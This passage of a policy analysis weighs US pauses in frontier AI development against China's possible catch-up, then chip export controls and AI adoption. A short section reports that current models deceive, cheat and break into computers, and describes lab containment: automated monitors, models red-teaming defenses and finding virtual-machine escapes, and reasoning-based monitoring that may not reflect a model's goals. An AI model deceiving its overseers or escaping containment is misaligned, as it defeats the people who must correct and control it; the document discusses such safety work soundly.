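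Companies have so far taken only tiny steps by comparison. OpenAI's two announced pauses add up to about 25 days, they covered only part of its work, and other American labs carried on. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

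Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Suppose they are right, and that China would otherwise automate white-collar work six months after the United States. The US lead in automating that work would then fall to between one and 2.5 months if Chinese progress were independent, or to between 3.5 and 4.25 months if half of it were copied. Amodei's speed limit could therefore use up as much of the lead as the three-month pause in the example, or more.

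### When a pause becomes unsafe

So far China has kept to its usual pace. It would be worse if China decided to start racing and Washington did not notice right away.

Suppose China pivots on the first day of a three-month pause. Its labs advance one and a half times as fast as before and no longer need to copy anything. They gain 4.5 months during the pause, cutting the US lead from six months to 1.5. If the United States then resumes at its old speed, unaware of the change, China keeps gaining half a month every month. Six months after the pivot, the lead is gone, whereas without the pause it would still be three months.

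The United States should stop slowing down before its lead reaches zero. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic made avoiding such a race a central aim and hoped that democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028. A pause that let China catch up could make later caution politically impossible.

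Suppose the United States has a six-month lead, faces the same pivot, and wants to stay at least one month ahead. How long it can safely pause then depends on how quickly it can notice the pivot and speed up in response.

| Time from pivot to American response | Longest safe pause |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 1 month |
| 10 months | None |

Every two months of delay in responding shortens the pause by one month. With the delay in the last row, the United States would only just keep its margin if it never paused, so a government that expects to respond more slowly than that could not keep the margin even by forgoing a pause.

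The numbers are deliberately pessimistic. China probably couldn't speed up by half overnight, given how slowly it can add compute, though a stolen model could help it immediately. It would be sensible to design the pause so that it can end early. If China pivoted to pursuing AGI, a pause that lapsed unless the president renewed it every month would set the United States back less than one with a fixed term, provided that someone was monitoring China for signs of the change.

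Restarting takes time too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume. In mid-August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. A company that paused without an emergency would probably restart faster, but planners shouldn't assume it could do so immediately.

### Objections to slowing down alone

Uncertainty about the size of the US lead over China is a stronger argument against long pauses than against short ones. Estimates for released models range from two or three months to about eight, and unreleased models on both sides could change the answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks what a lead means: in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Critics can reasonably object to giving up a lead that nobody can measure, and this is a good reason to plan with a low estimate.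 If the true lead is three months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on US progress, a three-month pause uses up the whole lead, while a one-month pause leaves two months.

China might also race in secret. It would have trouble hiding a large new data center, and it would gain only a limited amount by quietly pooling the chips it already has. A cheap new training method would be far easier to hide. Such a discovery would threaten the American lead whether or not American labs had paused, and satellites and spies would take just as long to find it. But a pause would leave the United States with a smaller lead by the time they did.

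Other American companies are a more immediate problem than China. In June, Scientific American quoted someone who dismissed Anthropic's call for a pause with the remark that "Elon Musk would never slow down". In September, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favorably to Amodei's plan, though that is far from stopping a training run. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out. Because its rivals carry on, a single company's pause does little to harm the national lead or improve national safety.

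The remedy is a rule that covers every frontier company, but antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on how fast to work, and Leicht says President Trump has shown no interest. The companies have not settled on a method either. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described Altman taking staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. No country other than China has close to enough compute to pass the United States during a pause of a few months.

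Another objection is that rules would entrench the largest firms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The suspicion is fair, given that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed a slowdown, as Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Its shares were on the market by the time of the November plan, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

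The plan could help entrench Anthropic, because a large company can afford evaluators, audits and monitoring more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would stop the company with the strongest new model from using that model to pull further ahead, while its rivals have 60 to 90 days to catch up. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to models near the frontier, which small companies rarely train. Karpf's complaint is about who sets the pace, and he agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous. If he is right, a public agency should set the length of the wait, as Amodei himself proposes.

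### What the time has to buy

People used to answer calls for a pause by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a fair question in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangers that worried people. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

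If a year's delay loses about 1% of AGI's total benefits, as assumed earlier, a three-month pause loses about a quarter of 1%. If the lost lead also adds half a percentage point to the chance that China dominates through AI, and that outcome is counted as being as bad as losing all the benefits, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than about three-quarters of a point. If China is not racing and would not start, that added risk shrinks toward zero, and the pause has to cut the chance of disaster by only about a quarter of a point.

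Even the lower figure depends on safety work, because waiting alone does not make models safer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If either is right, the United States cannot gain enough time on its own to solve the whole problem, and a pause of a few months should focus on problems that engineers can fix in that time.

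OpenAI's pauses give some idea of what those are. The company cut its riskier experiments off from the internet, isolated them from one another and put automated monitors on them. Staff are expected to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, a lasting overhead that is a better sign of seriousness than a two-week halt. OpenAI then had its own models attack the new defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the holes they found before the next large training run, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

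This work makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't give models the right goals. Some of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes down, which doesn't always reflect the model's goals, according to research by Anthropic scientists and others cited in Fortune (2026). A company that spent three months on containment alone would be better protected against its current models than against much stronger ones.

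Protecting model weights is probably the best use of a short pause, and it was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for its six-week delay. It reduces the danger from misuse and makes theft harder, which recovers some of the lead lost to the pause. If better security kept China from stealing one advance worth two months, it would more than make up for the month and a half lost in the example where half of Chinese progress is copied.

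A pause also needs a test for when to end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September during the company's second pause, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, work would resume when the evidence was good enough rather than on a preset date. But the US lead might shrink to its safe minimum first, and the United States would then have to resume without the evidence or find a way to slow China as well.

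## Are limits on AI chip sales to China still justified?

Export controls on chips are the United States' main tool for slowing China down. Washington adopted several of them when it was worried about a race to AGI, so anyone who doubts that China is racing has reason to ask whether to keep them. Sullivan and Feldman's framework doesn't help much, because they take no position on chip sales for most of the worlds in which China is not racing. Whether the controls are still justified depends on what they are for, and their supporters have offered at least six reasons.

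### How the controls developed

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning. China planned to buy American AI chips until it could replace them with its own, and the administration wanted to prevent both. It applied the ban to the whole country because a narrower ban on military buyers had not worked. American companies had obeyed that ban, but resellers inside China passed chips to the military. Weaker chips stayed legal, so Chinese chipmakers still faced foreign competition at the low end.

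Allen's account is mostly about military power. The historian Chris Miller thinks "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Officials had noticed that language models kept improving with more data and compute. Neither account depends on China having been racing to AGI in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the month after the controls were introduced.

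Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train the models that made it famous. The administration changed its performance thresholds in 2023 to cover these chips too. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost worldwide, with easier terms for some countries than others. Chip companies and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many writers call the May 2025 announcement a repeal.

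President Trump at first tightened the limits. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. But in December 2025 he said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The government reviews each application, requires sellers to check that the buyer is not military, and caps exports to China at half of what American customers buy. It also takes 25% of the price, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

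Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". The 25% charge is hard to defend on security grounds, because paying the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip any safer.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The US approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips reached them at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that shipments were "trivial", as ChinaTechNews reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). American reluctance wasn't the main reason for the low shipments. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster.

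Beijing was the main constraint on H200 sales to China. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter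 that ended on October 25.

That revenue looks too small for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. In late 2025 an unofficial seller in China would have charged about 2 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $35,000 a chip. At that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 70,000 chips, and at half the price fewer than 140,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sold, or other sellers had brought them to Hong Kong, or Reuters' two sources were wrong about the number. The 600,000 figure is therefore uncertain.

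Chinese companies want more AI chips than Beijing lets in. By the end of October the same server cost more than 6 million yuan, and a server with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. Smugglers meet some of this demand. On December 3 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

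Washington tightened other limits in November. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip ban by renting the same chips in other countries. ("Super intelligence" here means AI.) Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an American company will use them.

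Congress may go further. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three that leaders plan to attach to the annual defense bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
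- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

### Keeping AGI out of Chinese hands

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas makes the case for the controls as a way for the United States to reach AGI first. He argues that their real target is AGI rather than semiconductors, and that they limit China's compute while the United States builds up its own.

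Harithas cares less about national totals than about how many chips a single lab can use. He forecast that at the end of 2025 China would have about 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, not counting smuggled ones. Even so, he thought China could put together a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American training site of the time, and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. The controls would constrain China later, because if training one frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, China can't assemble that many by combining smuggled, weakened and homemade ones.

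The argument that the limits prevent a Chinese AGI project depends heavily on China's goals, because someone has to decide to concentrate the chips. China's chips have mostly been spread across many small sites. If Beijing does not want to concentrate them, it would not start such a project even if it could buy more chips.

One complication is that if a lack of chips is keeping China from racing, the success of the controls would look just like Chinese indifference to AGI. Another is that Chinese labs have goals of their own. Beijing told DeepSeek, whose founder wants AGI, and other companies that they could buy H200s for training. So even if the state isn't racing, it was willing to let some of its best imported chips go to the labs that most want to reach the frontier.

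### Chinese military demand for AI chips

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for goods and services, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used them to find out what it wants from AI. In an early study, they reviewed 21,088 contracts from April to November 2020. Every purchase of AI chips they found specified American products. At that time, before the 2022 controls, the PLA had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips, because Chinese companies made few of them and resellers could reliably get around the ban on military buyers.

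Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, argues for strict controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), citing a newer CSET study of thousands of public procurement documents. In these documents, PLA units requested tools that don't require AGI. They asked for drone swarms that can coordinate attacks, and for software that picks out targets on land, at sea, in the air and in space. They also wanted systems that combine battlefield data and predict what an enemy will do, which Bresnick thinks may be meant to make up for inexperienced officers. Other requests covered deepfakes, satellite targeting and undersea sensors that might track American submarines.

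The study looks at requests, so it can't show whether the PLA received what it asked for or whether any of it became a working weapon. The PLA also probably keeps its most sensitive projects out of public documents. Many of the requests were for small sums and had short deadlines, which Bresnick takes as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas to see what works.

Bresnick describes two ways American chips help the PLA. The PLA can buy them through middlemen, and nothing suggests that American companies supply it directly. It can also adopt Chinese language models trained on American chips. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents.

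Countrywide controls are a poor way to stop direct purchases by the PLA. If the PLA needs 5,000 advanced chips for its experiments, that is less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, and a military buyer would presumably get priority. Controls have more effect on the second route, because having less compute makes Chinese models weaker for all users. But many of these models are open-weight, and the PLA can also download American open-weight models.

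*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, objects that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. The documents weaken this objection, because an army can use an open-weight model without its developer's help. The essay is more persuasive on rented chips. It argues that no government would let its military process sensitive data in a foreign data center, so military use is a weak reason to restrict remote access, except where Chinese labs rent chips to train models that the PLA later adopts.

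Bresnick himself accepts that computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips and that stricter limits would not cripple Chinese military AI in every area. He calls controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time to adapt. His evidence shows that the PLA wants AI and American chips, whatever Beijing thinks of AGI, but not how much the controls have held back China's military capability.

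### Surveillance, everyday AI and a sudden change of course

Limiting surveillance is another reason for chip limits that doesn't depend on China racing to build AGI. The AI Overwatch Act would require the US government to verify that buyers of advanced chips do not support surveillance or military activities that threaten American interests, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. If China puts adoption first, it may well want more surveillance, since governance is one of the six fields in its AI Plus policy. Chip limits probably do little to stop cameras from recognizing faces, because older or Chinese-made chips can handle that kind of computer vision. They might do more to limit the use of large language models to read millions of people's messages.

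The United States could also want to restrict how much AI China can run at home and sell abroad. This reason is stronger if China is not pursuing AGI, because chip limits then obstruct what Beijing wants. The H20 ban was an attempt to do this, since that chip is mainly useful for inference. Beijing's instruction to save H200s for training makes less difference than it seems, because every H200 a company uses for training frees Chinese chips to serve its customers.

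But most of the AI this would hold back is in factories, offices and hospitals. Allen denies that the controls amount to decoupling and says they target advanced versions of niche products. That would be hard to defend if the aim were to slow China's ordinary use of AI. Some Americans would consider this aim fair economic competition, but the US would probably get less help from allies, who agreed to restrict a military rival and might not agree to restrict a trading partner.

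Chip limits also slow any Chinese pivot to AGI, which gives Washington more time to notice and respond. H200s calculate about as fast as H100s and have better memory, so 600,000 of them would add about 30% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. That wouldn't be enough for China to overtake the United States, but it would leave Washington less time to respond. Selling is also harder to reverse than refusing to sell, because Washington can approve a license later but can't recover chips already in China.

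The case for chip limits as insurance requires only that China might race to build AGI one day. It is strongest if Chinese leaders are holding back because they doubt that AGI is near. If they are holding back because they dislike the idea of AGI, they are less likely to change course, and the limits are less useful as insurance.

The last reason for the limits is bargaining power. Trump's offer of the H200 followed trade negotiations and a summit with Xi, and Bresnick thinks Beijing's restrictions on rare earths, which many industries depend on, had frightened Washington into seeking a truce over technology. A control is useful in negotiations only if the other side wants it lifted. Chinese companies were paying triple for H200s, but their government was keeping hundreds of thousands of them out, so it had little reason to give up much for more. Controls on chipmaking equipment may give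 Washington more leverage, because China still can't make its own advanced lithography machines. But if Washington trades a control away, it loses that control as insurance against China pivoting to AGI.

| Reason for chip limits | Does it need China to be racing? | How well do chip limits serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying China AGI | Mostly, unless a lack of chips is what prevents a race | Badly now, better if frontier training comes to need millions of chips |
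| Slowing military AI | No | Little effect on small purchases, more on the models the PLA adopts |
| Limiting surveillance | No | Little effect on cameras, perhaps more on reading messages |
| Restricting the AI that China runs and exports | No, and it is stronger if China puts adoption first | Well, as long as Chinese chips are scarce |
| Keeping a pivot slow | No, only that China might race later | Well, unless China steals a model or finds a cheap training method |
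| Bargaining power | No, though a racing China would offer more | Badly for the H200, perhaps better for equipment |

### What the limits cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to measure. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on remote access to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's overall revenue would not suffer because other customers were already waiting for its newer chips. While that demand lasts, other customers will buy most of the chips that Chinese customers can't, at a similar price. The cost would be much higher if the AI boom ended. Equipment makers may be less able to replace lost Chinese sales. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come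 from China.

The most serious objection is that the limits push China to make its own chips. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from less than 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. Chen also says that the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" among Chinese companies.

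But market share exaggerates the change. Suppose Chinese companies buy 90 foreign chips and 10 Chinese ones, and a ban then removes 80 of the foreign ones. The Chinese share rises from 10% to 50% even though Chinese producers sell no more chips than before. Chinese output has grown a lot, but Beijing wanted that long before 2022. Allen points to a $100 billion program of chip subsidies announced in 2014 and an official plan from 2015 to replace imports. Beijing has also told data centers to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and it held back H200s when Washington was offering them. The experience of 2026 suggests that loosening the limits is not enough to keep China dependent on American chips.

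How much the limits speed up Chinese production matters because the effect compounds over time. Suppose China's output in 2026 is equivalent to 900,000 H100s, and that it then grows by 50% a year if the United States sells China another million a year, or by 70% a year if it sells none.

| Years after 2026 | Chips China has added if the US sells | Chips China has added if the US does not sell |
|---|---|---|
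| 1 | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 5.4 million | 4.1 million |
| 3 | 9.4 million | 8.6 million |
| 4 | 15.0 million | 16.1 million |

On these numbers, refusing to sell leaves China with fewer chips than selling would for the first three years, and more after that. If the refusal had no effect on Chinese output, as Bresnick in effect argues, the shortfall would instead grow by a million chips every year. People who expect AGI within three years can support the limits on either assumption, but those who expect it in ten need to know how the limits affect Chinese chip production, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

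The limits may also have changed the kind of AI that China makes. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward making models cheaper to run. The study shows only an association, since a popular new model released in the same weeks could have had the same effect. If the limits did contribute to these changes, they helped create the cheap open-weight models that now compete with American ones abroad.

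The controls do diplomatic harm that is hard to measure. Beijing retaliated in 2025 with restrictions on rare earths and other minerals, which threatened production at foreign carmakers. In July 2026 it denounced the measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The Cairo Review adds that the controls make cooperation on AI safety harder and could give Beijing a new reason to move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made. The danger to Taiwan depends on Beijing believing that American companies are close to AGI and that China is about to lose something decisive. A government that doubts AGI has less reason to make such a move, though its doubts might not last.

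### Does the case depend on superintelligence being close?

The Brookings commentary, from February 2026, argues that a chip blockade might make sense if superintelligence were a few years away and needed the best chips, because even a short delay for China could give the United States a permanent advantage. In its view, however, AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall", models were becoming interchangeable, and Chinese companies were producing good ones anyway. It concludes that strict limits would cost American companies the world's largest chip market for very little benefit, and that Trump was right to loosen them.

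The Brookings argument is about technology and hardly depends on China's goals. The commentary even uses a scenario from Sullivan and Feldman in which China is racing at full speed. Beijing could ignore superintelligence when it is near or spend heavily on it when it is far away. Evidence that China is not racing therefore doesn't support the Brookings argument, and evidence of a plateau would not show that China had lost interest.

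AI progress did not plateau. Within months American models were so good at hacking that the administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's, and by September AI was speeding up AI research. This removes the commentary's reason for thinking that superintelligence isn't close, though it doesn't prove that it is. Readers who accepted the commentary's reasoning in February should now want tighter limits on chip sales than they did then.

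Faster AI progress also makes China's present goals a less reliable guide to its future ones. The faster AI improves, the more likely Beijing is to start pursuing AGI, and the more useful any chips it already has would be. If progress had stalled, China would have little reason to start, and limiting chip sales as a precaution would achieve little.

The commentary's other arguments do not depend on a plateau. It correctly says that Chinese labs have built good models despite the controls, and that the controls help Chinese chipmakers win customers. But it judges strict limits almost entirely by whether they would deny China superintelligence, and gives little attention to the PLA, which wanted American chips before people in Washington were talking about superintelligence.

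### Do the limits address the wrong contest?

Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School argue in a joint paper that how widely a country uses AI matters most. In the interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Chen calls this diffusion, rather than model performance or AGI, the "end game." Getting AI into factories requires local governments that follow central guidance, investors willing to fund applications, and large manufacturers willing to try out robots. An American chip ban doesn't remove any of these conditions, which don't come from having the best language model either.

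Chen sees language models as one of several contests going on at once, and he accepts that the chip controls have slowed China's leading labs. He also calls frontier breakthroughs enormously important, since robots still lack models that understand the physical world. He does not go as far as some critics, who would conclude that the controls target the wrong contest.

Chen worries that if DeepSeek and Huawei build a complete set of Chinese chips, models and applications, China could export it to poorer countries that care about price, and American influence would shrink. He says that DeepSeek's V4 model is designed to run well on Huawei's chips and was not trained on Nvidia's. But Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If V4 counts as a leading model, both can't be right. If China still trains on Nvidia chips,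 it is further from independence than Chen suggests.

Huawei also makes too few chips now to supply China, let alone much of the world. Over the next few years, chip limits probably hold back Chinese exports of AI services more than they help them. Over ten years Chen could well be right, for the same reason that the balance in the example above shifts after the third year. His argument is a good one against relying on chip limits alone, but a weaker one for lifting them, since Beijing would keep building its own supply either way.

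### Selling, renting and making chips

A government that no longer believes it is in a race with China to build AGI can judge each kind of limit separately. The case is strongest for limits on chipmaking equipment. They help keep a pivot to AGI slow, and they also reduce the main drawback of refusing to sell chips, which is that it increases demand for Chinese ones. Chinese factories can't meet that demand until they have the machines. In the example, output would be less likely to grow by 70% a year if equipment stayed scarce. But these limits need allies' support. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States account for nearly 90% of the world's sales of this equipment, and the American Action Forum warns that where allies' rules have been looser than American ones, foreign companies have made the sales that American companies couldn't.

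Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are safer than chips they own at home, because American rules still apply to them. The November rule, for example, gave data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a license, whereas no rule could have recalled H200s already in China. If Beijing began pursuing AGI, Washington could cut off the rented chips within weeks. Renting also preserves revenue for American suppliers and is of little direct use to the PLA.

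American policy in late 2026 is therefore partly backward. It makes renting chips harder while leaving H200 sales possible, though neither Nvidia nor Beijing is taking much advantage of this at the moment. Supporters of the November rule could reply that a lab can train a powerful model on rented chips and take the weights home, so cutting off its access afterward would be too late. That is a good reason to limit how many chips one Chinese lab can rent, but a weaker reason to treat a bank that wants to run a chatbot the same way. Because the rule requires licenses rather than banning renting, officials could approve the bank and refuse the lab.

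How loose the limits should be depends on why China is not racing. If Chinese leaders simply don't want AGI, Washington could approve a good deal of renting and some sales of older chips, and keep its strictest limits for chipmaking equipment and buyers with military connections. If the reason is a shortage of chips, large sales could start the race that Washington fears. The evidence points at least partly to a shortage, which is a reason not to sell chips close to the frontier. Location tracking would help in either case, because the United States can hardly decide how many chips to let China have without knowing, even to within a factor of five, how many have already been smuggled in.

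## Should the United States put adoption at home ahead of the frontier?

A well-known theory supports Hao Chen's view that wide use of AI will decide the contest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, whoever invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving and has uses in most industries.

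Ding argues that a country rises by putting new technology to use across its economy, rather than by dominating a few fast-growing new industries, as an older view holds. A government that holds the older view pays for elite research and guards the results, while one that agrees with Ding worries about whether it has enough ordinary engineers, because they fit new technology into banks, farms and machine shops.

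### Japan and the computer

Japan is one of Ding's main cases. By the late 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. But Japanese companies outside electronics, especially in services, were slow to make good use of computers. Computers spread faster through the American economy, where universities were turning out large numbers of computer science graduates and ordinary businesses could find people to write and adapt software. American productivity surged in the 1990s while Japan stagnated, although the older view implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States.

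Japan may have failed to catch up with the United States for other reasons. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews of the book with Ding's reply, David Kang thinks Japan had too few people to catch up and was too comfortable to reform. China has four times the American population, so it could match total American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that size alone is a poor guide to power, and prefers a measure that combines total output with output per person. Multiplying the two puts Japan at about 60% of the American level at its peak (0.71 × 0.85) and China, with 65% of American output, at about 10% (0.65 × 0.16). The figure for China seems too low for a country whose armed forces worry the Pentagon far more than postwar Japan's ever did, so Kang is probably right that size deserves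 more weight.

Daniel Drezner's objections are more practical. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, the benefits can take decades to arrive, and Ding says little about the politics of adoption, which creates losers as well as winners. Ding answers that patents give some early signs, and that governments can at least use his theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

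The long delay is the hardest part of Ding's theory to apply to AI. If AGI arrives within a few years, it could do much of the work of integrating itself into businesses, and countries that were slow to start might not have decades to catch up. The theory is also about economic growth, and Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The theory therefore gives no reason to dismiss the fear that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

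### Five races

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND leave room for both invention and adoption. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China:

1. Inventing better models, up to AGI.
2. Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.
3. Using AI throughout the economy while managing the disruption.
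4. Supplying the rest of the world with AI infrastructure.
5. A race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid.

They think the United States may have a narrow lead in invention but is much weaker in the other races. Some Chinese factories, for instance, already run around the clock without workers.

Kahl and Mitre don't rank the five races. They want Washington to make sure AI labs have compute, data, talent and energy, and to push AI into factories and retrain workers, but they don't say which should come first if there isn't enough for everything. Hurrying to win the race to invent also makes it harder to stay out of the race to the bottom.

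### Which country uses AI more?

Estimates of American adoption range from 18% to 78%, mostly because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) used data from the Census Bureau's large survey of businesses with employees, collected from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because most American firms are small and large ones use AI more. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% use AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

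The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, reported in Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). It is the share of the labor force working at companies that have adopted AI, so it includes people who never use it. About 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's data paid for AI, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Ramp's customers may not be typical, and its data leave out businesses that use only free tools.

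Small changes in a survey question also affect measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use AI in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Some of the apparent rise in American adoption, from about 7% in early 2025 to 18% a year later, therefore comes from the new question.

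Comparisons with China have the same problem. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys by the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft and finds that they contradict one another. The table adds figures for the public from China Innovation Watch (2026) and for cloud computing from DigiChina.

| Measure | China | United States | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
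| Organizations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 83% | 65% | How much they use it |
| Organizations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 56% | 57% | How much they use it; it covers Greater China and North America |
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% | Perhaps some use of Chinese apps |
| People who use generative AI (2025) | 42.8% | 54.6% | What they use it for |
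| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | How many workers there are, and whether the robots use AI |
| Use of cloud computing | About 28% | About 60% | Firms that run AI on their own computers |

The higher estimate of how many people in China use AI is nearly three times the lower one. The United States is ahead by either estimate, but the comparison using the higher one may cover different age groups in each country. That estimate, 602 million users, is 42.8% of China's whole population, including small children, while the American figure appears to come from a survey of adults under 65. Counting the same ages in both countries would shrink the American lead and might reverse it.

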